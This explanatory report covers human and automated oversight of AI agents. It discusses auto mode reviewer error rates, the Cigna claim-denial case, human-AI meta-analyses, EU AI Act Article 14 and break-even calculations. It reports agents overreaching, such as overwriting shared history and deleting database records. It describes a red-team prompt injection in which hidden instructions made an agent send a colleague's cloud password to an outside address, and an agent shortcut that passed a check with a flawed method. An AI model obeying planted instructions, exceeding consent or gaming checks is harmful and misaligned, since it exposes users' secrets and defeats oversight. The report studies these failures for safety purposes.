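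More than twenty default rules define what the reviewer should block, such as permanently destroying data, turning off security logs or running code on a live system without permission. Anthropic says the reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Auto mode also suspends users' broadest standing permissions, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let dangerous commands skip the review.

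Anthropic published these error rates when it introduced auto mode:

| | Quick answer only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 tested) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach allowed (52 tested) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data allowed (1,000 tested) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but lets through more harmful actions. Calculated from the results for ordinary actions and real overreach, the decision criterion rises from about −0.1 to 0.8, which means the reviewer is more willing to allow actions. But d′ also rises, from about 2.9 to 3.6, so the reviewer gets better at telling the two kinds of action apart.

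The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 cases also exclude any overreach that nobody noticed. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but thought the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a set of changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

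Anthropic has since improved the reviewer, and a later version stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the comparison with paid testers. In an outside red-team exercise, where specialists looked for ways past the reviewer, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

### Comparing flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety software had flagged for review in May and June 2026. A model graded each session for serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database. It found such harm in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

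This doesn't show that auto mode caused the difference, because users chose which mode to work in. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article for Anthropic about its customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who normally uses auto mode but checks each action himself when working on live infrastructure. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the work in which an agent can do serious harm, so the two modes could have different results even if both kinds of review are equally good.

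The percentages also don't account for how often the software flagged each kind of session. Suppose it flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, perhaps because agents do more in a session when nobody interrupts them. Serious harm would then appear in 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, making auto mode look slightly worse. Auto mode would look worse whenever the software flagged its sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones. Anthropic could settle this by publishing the flagging rates, but separating the effect of the mode from the effect of the work people choose to do in it would require assigning the mode at random.

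### When an automated reviewer is too suspicious

An automated reviewer that raises too many false alarms sends work back to the people it was supposed to relieve. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models as overseers. Each model was told what a user wanted and judged restaurant recommendations supposedly made by another AI system. Half of the recommendations were correct. The other half broke one of the user's requirements, and the evidence was always in reviews that the overseer could read.

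The researchers varied only the trace, an account of how the other system had supposedly checked its answer. Compared with no trace, a detailed trace reduced the share of wrong recommendations that the overseers accepted from 1.4% to 0%, but raised the share of correct ones that they rejected from 39% to 60%. Their d′ changed little, so they mainly became more willing to reject.

When half the recommendations are wrong, the detailed trace is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If 1% were wrong and the miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 1,500 times as bad.

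Part of the problem was that the researchers displayed the reviews without naming the restaurant each one described. The overseers gave this as the reason for about 60% of their wrong rejections. Adding the names reduced false alarms in all five models, but in three of them, false alarms still rose as the trace became more detailed. The other two, both made by Anthropic, barely reacted to the trace even without the names, so the large difference between models isn't visible in the average.

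The results may not carry over to agents' actions. There were only 19 tasks, and no error was hard to find, so a detailed trace might still mislead an overseer about a well-hidden error. Chen and colleagues suggest removing or shortening the trace for models that perform worse with it. Anthropic's reviewer already works without the agent's explanations, and in Anthropic's tests it was worse at detecting overreach when it could read them.

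### Whether the trust has only moved

Someone who stops checking an agent's actions has to trust the reviewer, the sandbox and the people who built them, and these can fail too. In the attack on Claude Cowork, the widely used isolation software worked as intended, but a part that Anthropic had written itself failed. Anthropic also reports three flaws in Claude Code that let a malicious project run code before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Users can seldom inspect such parts themselves. Willison (2026) complains that sandboxes rarely come with thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them, though he praises Anthropic's account of its own sandboxes.

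The best reply is that people can test an automated reviewer much more thoroughly than a human one. A company can run the same 1,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless actions through it after every update and compare the error rates. The same test would take one person about 61 hours at 20 seconds an action, and they would tire and start to remember the answers.

This reply depends on someone doing the tests, and so far most of the published figures for auto mode come from the company that sells it. Automated review also carries a wider risk than a tired developer missing a dangerous command on one project. A weakness in a shared reviewer affects everyone who uses it, and an attacker who finds the weakness can exploit it repeatedly.

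A sandbox can limit the damage when the reviewer is wrong. In an exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a ready-made set of instructions. The instructions included a hidden request to read the colleague's cloud password and send it to an outside address. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer that compares actions with the user's instructions may approve the theft, because the instructions came from the user. A sandbox that blocks access to the password file or the outside address would still stop it.

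Some of the customers in Vorwerck's article combine these methods. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, let the reviewer judge most commands but block the most dangerous ones, such as those that delete a folder and everything in it. One of them also reads every code review the agent writes for him before it goes to colleagues. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has set auto mode not to approve emails and chat messages to other people. These precautions cover the deletions and messages that are hardest to reverse. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so they may not be typical.

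## When to decline automation

Narrower permissions and automated reviewers leave fewer errors for people to catch. If the remaining errors are serious and people can't catch them, a company or government agency can decline to automate the work. Many instead keep the system and require a person to approve its decisions.

### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that this requirement often does harm. He surveyed 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and official guidance, and his argument goes like this:

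1. The policies let an agency use a risky algorithm on condition that a person oversees its decisions.
2. Most research suggests that people can't do this reliably. They follow wrong advice, and when they override an algorithm they often make the decision worse.
3. The condition therefore leaves the risk in place, but it reassures lawmakers and the public, who then examine the algorithm less closely.
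4. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who made the final decision, and the officials who chose the system escape it.

One of his examples is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police acted on a false match from a facial recognition system. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but someone else had chosen the tool, which gave them about 24 wrong matches for every right one.

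In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers instead, because the nearest operator takes the blame for events they had little control over.

Green doesn't want agencies to let algorithms run without human oversight. He proposes that an agency first publish a report explaining why an algorithm suits the decision. If the agency relies on human oversight, the report would have to include evidence that the oversight works, from experiments with ordinary people and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after the public or an elected body approved the report, and would then have to keep monitoring how staff used it.

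This proposal is weak because it requires evidence only for the new system. Officials working without an algorithm also make mistakes, and Green himself cites evidence that algorithms can predict some outcomes more accurately and fairly. A fair test would also measure the errors of unaided staff.

### Claims denied in 1.2 seconds

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had signed off on more than 300,000 refusals to pay in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Nobody could read the decisions that quickly. At that rate, the refusals took about 100 hours in total, whereas spending 20 seconds on each would have taken nearly 1,700 hours.

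Software called PxDx compared the code for each test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and flagged claims where the two didn't match. According to former employees, doctors then signed the refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one said. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the signatures may have served more to meet that requirement than to check the claims.

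Cigna (2023) replied that PxDx is simple code-matching software, not artificial intelligence or an algorithm. The company said it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, only after the patient has had the treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra if Cigna refuses a claim. On a separate page, Cigna says it pays 94% of the claims automatically and its medical directors review those where the codes don't match. It had also told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them.

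The speed of the approvals doesn't show how many refusals were wrong, since a doctor who read every file might have agreed with most of them. The 94% figure isn't evidence against the criticism either, because it covers claims that no doctor had to judge.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claims for wrongly denied benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, Courthouse News reported. He let them pursue a claim that Cigna had breached its fiduciary duty, its legal obligation to act in plan members' interests. The parties dispute, among other things, whether it is enough that a medical director "pushes the button". In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken federal benefits law.

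Both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the proposed schedule, the plaintiffs would ask on 29 October 2026 to represent everyone affected. The court had earlier set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### What a weak check can still do

Defenders of human oversight can reply that catching errors is only one of its purposes. It also gives the public someone to hold accountable, lets people appeal to a person when they object to a decision, and respects their dignity by having a person consider their case. Green partly agrees. He accepts that individual justice requires human judgment when a decision depends on ethics or context, and he cites research in which people found it dehumanising to have an algorithm evaluate them.

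However, signing a file without reading it does little for any of these purposes. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician, in a letter signed by a doctor who had rejected about 60,000 claims in a month. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

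The appeal worked because someone independent finally read the record. But Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal, so appeals can't replace a good first decision. Appeals also come too late when an agent has already deleted the only copy of a file.

A second reply is that an imperfect check still stops some harm. This is true, and it is a good reason to keep a weak check on a system that will run anyway. Whether it also justifies switching the system on depends on how much harm gets past the check.

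### Whether adding a person improves the result

A person who reviews every decision can also make a system worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64). But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

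| Experiments | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| Creating content, such as text or images | 0.19 |
| People better than AI | 0.46 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |

The gain for creating content could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically reliable.

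In one set of experiments, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a reviewer does with an approval request. But most of these experiments measured average performance, while many human checks exist mainly to stop rare disasters. A reviewer could wrongly refuse enough harmless actions to lower overall accuracy and still prevent a deletion that would have ruined the company. The comparison is also slightly harsh, because the researchers chose the better of the two after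 seeing the results, and part of its lead may have been luck.

An update limited to generative AI, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers and found a similar pattern. In the 171 comparisons that included AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI did different parts of the task, but this is only an association. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage.

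These results support replacing human approval with automation in some cases, as well as declining automation in others. If an algorithm is clearly better than people at a routine decision, asking a person to approve each case may add errors. Green likewise recommends relying mainly on the algorithm when it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion.

### What Article 14 asks

The EU's AI Act takes the approach that Green criticises, though it is more specific than most of the policies he surveyed. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or a welfare benefit. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

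- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

If a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in camera footage, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, border control, migration and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The exception could therefore cover cases like the arrest in Detroit.

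Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that instructions don't prevent the bias.

The EU postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The amending law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

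### The right answer by the wrong method

Some errors are hard to catch because the result looks correct. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, describe one from their fieldwork at a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all.

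That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent would have passed. The team found the mistake only when it reviewed the agent's steps. With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong answer.

Reviewing an agent's steps can take longer than the task is worth. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents worked out which two American presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

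Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know what the system can do, can see what it is doing and can control it. In the agent systems they observed, developers mostly added ways to intervene, such as confirmation prompts, and neglected to help users understand the system or see what it was doing. Users then risk becoming "moral crumple zones", people blamed for failures they had little control over. Passi and Singh want companies to assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise for it, and to give independent reviewers access to the records after a failure.

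The fieldwork doesn't show how often people miss such errors. The laboratory was also testing agents and examined their work afterwards, so its researchers probably looked harder for errors than most users would. Passi and Singh think agents will always need human oversight, but their conditions also give a reason to decline automation. If a company can't spare an expert to review the method, it shouldn't rely on an agent for work where the method matters.

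### A break-even catch rate

A simple calculation shows how good a check must be to justify automation. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, each of which saves $20 compared with doing the work by hand and costs $5 to review. Ten of the actions are harmful and cost $5,000 each if nobody stops them. People doing the work by hand would never cause such harm. With a catch rate of H:

net gain = 1,000 × ($20 − $5) − 10 × (1 − H) × $5,000

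| Catch rate | Harmful actions missed | Saving after review costs | Cost of harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | $15,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 gain |
| 70% | 3 | $15,000 | $15,000 | Break-even |
| 13.6% | 8.64 | $15,000 | $43,200 | $28,200 loss |
| No review | 10 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $30,000 loss |

The 13.6% is the catch rate of Anthropic's paid testers. If the agent had to run, reviewers this weak would still be worth their cost because they reduce the loss by $1,800. But the company would do better not to use the agent. A weak check can therefore be worth keeping without justifying the system, as Green argues.

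The break-even rate depends heavily on what happens without the agent. If people working by hand would cause four harmful actions, the rate falls from 70% to 30%. False alarms matter less here. If reviewers wrongly refuse 5% of the harmless actions and someone does that work by hand, the rate rises only to about 72%.

The company also has to know its catch rate. If it has planted only 20 errors to measure that rate, it could measure 90% when the true rate is 68%, and at 68% it would lose $1,000. The figure of ten harmful actions is also an estimate. With 20 harmful actions, the break-even rate would be 85%.

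The calculation doesn't account for who bears the $5,000 losses. If customers do, the company gains at any catch rate and gains most with no review, so the decision shouldn't rest with the company alone. Averages are also a poor guide when a single miss could kill someone or bankrupt the company.

### Declining part of the work

A company can often keep most of the savings by declining only part of the automation.

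**One step can stay manual.** Suppose eight of the ten harmful actions are among 100 payments to new suppliers. If staff make those payments by hand, the company gives up $2,000 in savings. The other 900 actions save $18,000 and include two harmful ones that cost $10,000 in total, so the company gains $8,000 even if nobody reviews them. Paying reviewers who catch 13.6% of harmful actions would reduce that gain to about $4,900.

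Capping the number of automated actions makes a loss smaller, but it can turn the loss into a gain only if reviewers catch a larger share of harmful actions when they have fewer actions to check. If they catch 40% of harmful actions when checking 1,000 actions but 90% when checking 200, the company loses $15,000 without the cap and gains $2,000 with it.

**Automation makes sense only when people can check the results easily.** If a proper review takes $18 of an expert's time instead of $5, the share of errors it must catch to break even rises from 70% to 96%. The biology laboratory had a much easier check for another task, in which an agent labelled when a fly's leg was on the ground. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so the lead researcher could look at a plot of their positions and see at once if something was badly wrong.

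Even so, the plot couldn't reveal every error. One programming language used there counts from zero and another from one, so an agent that moved data between them could attach every label to the wrong video frame while the plot still looked plausible. Before relying on a quick check, a team should plant errors like this one to see whether the check reveals them.
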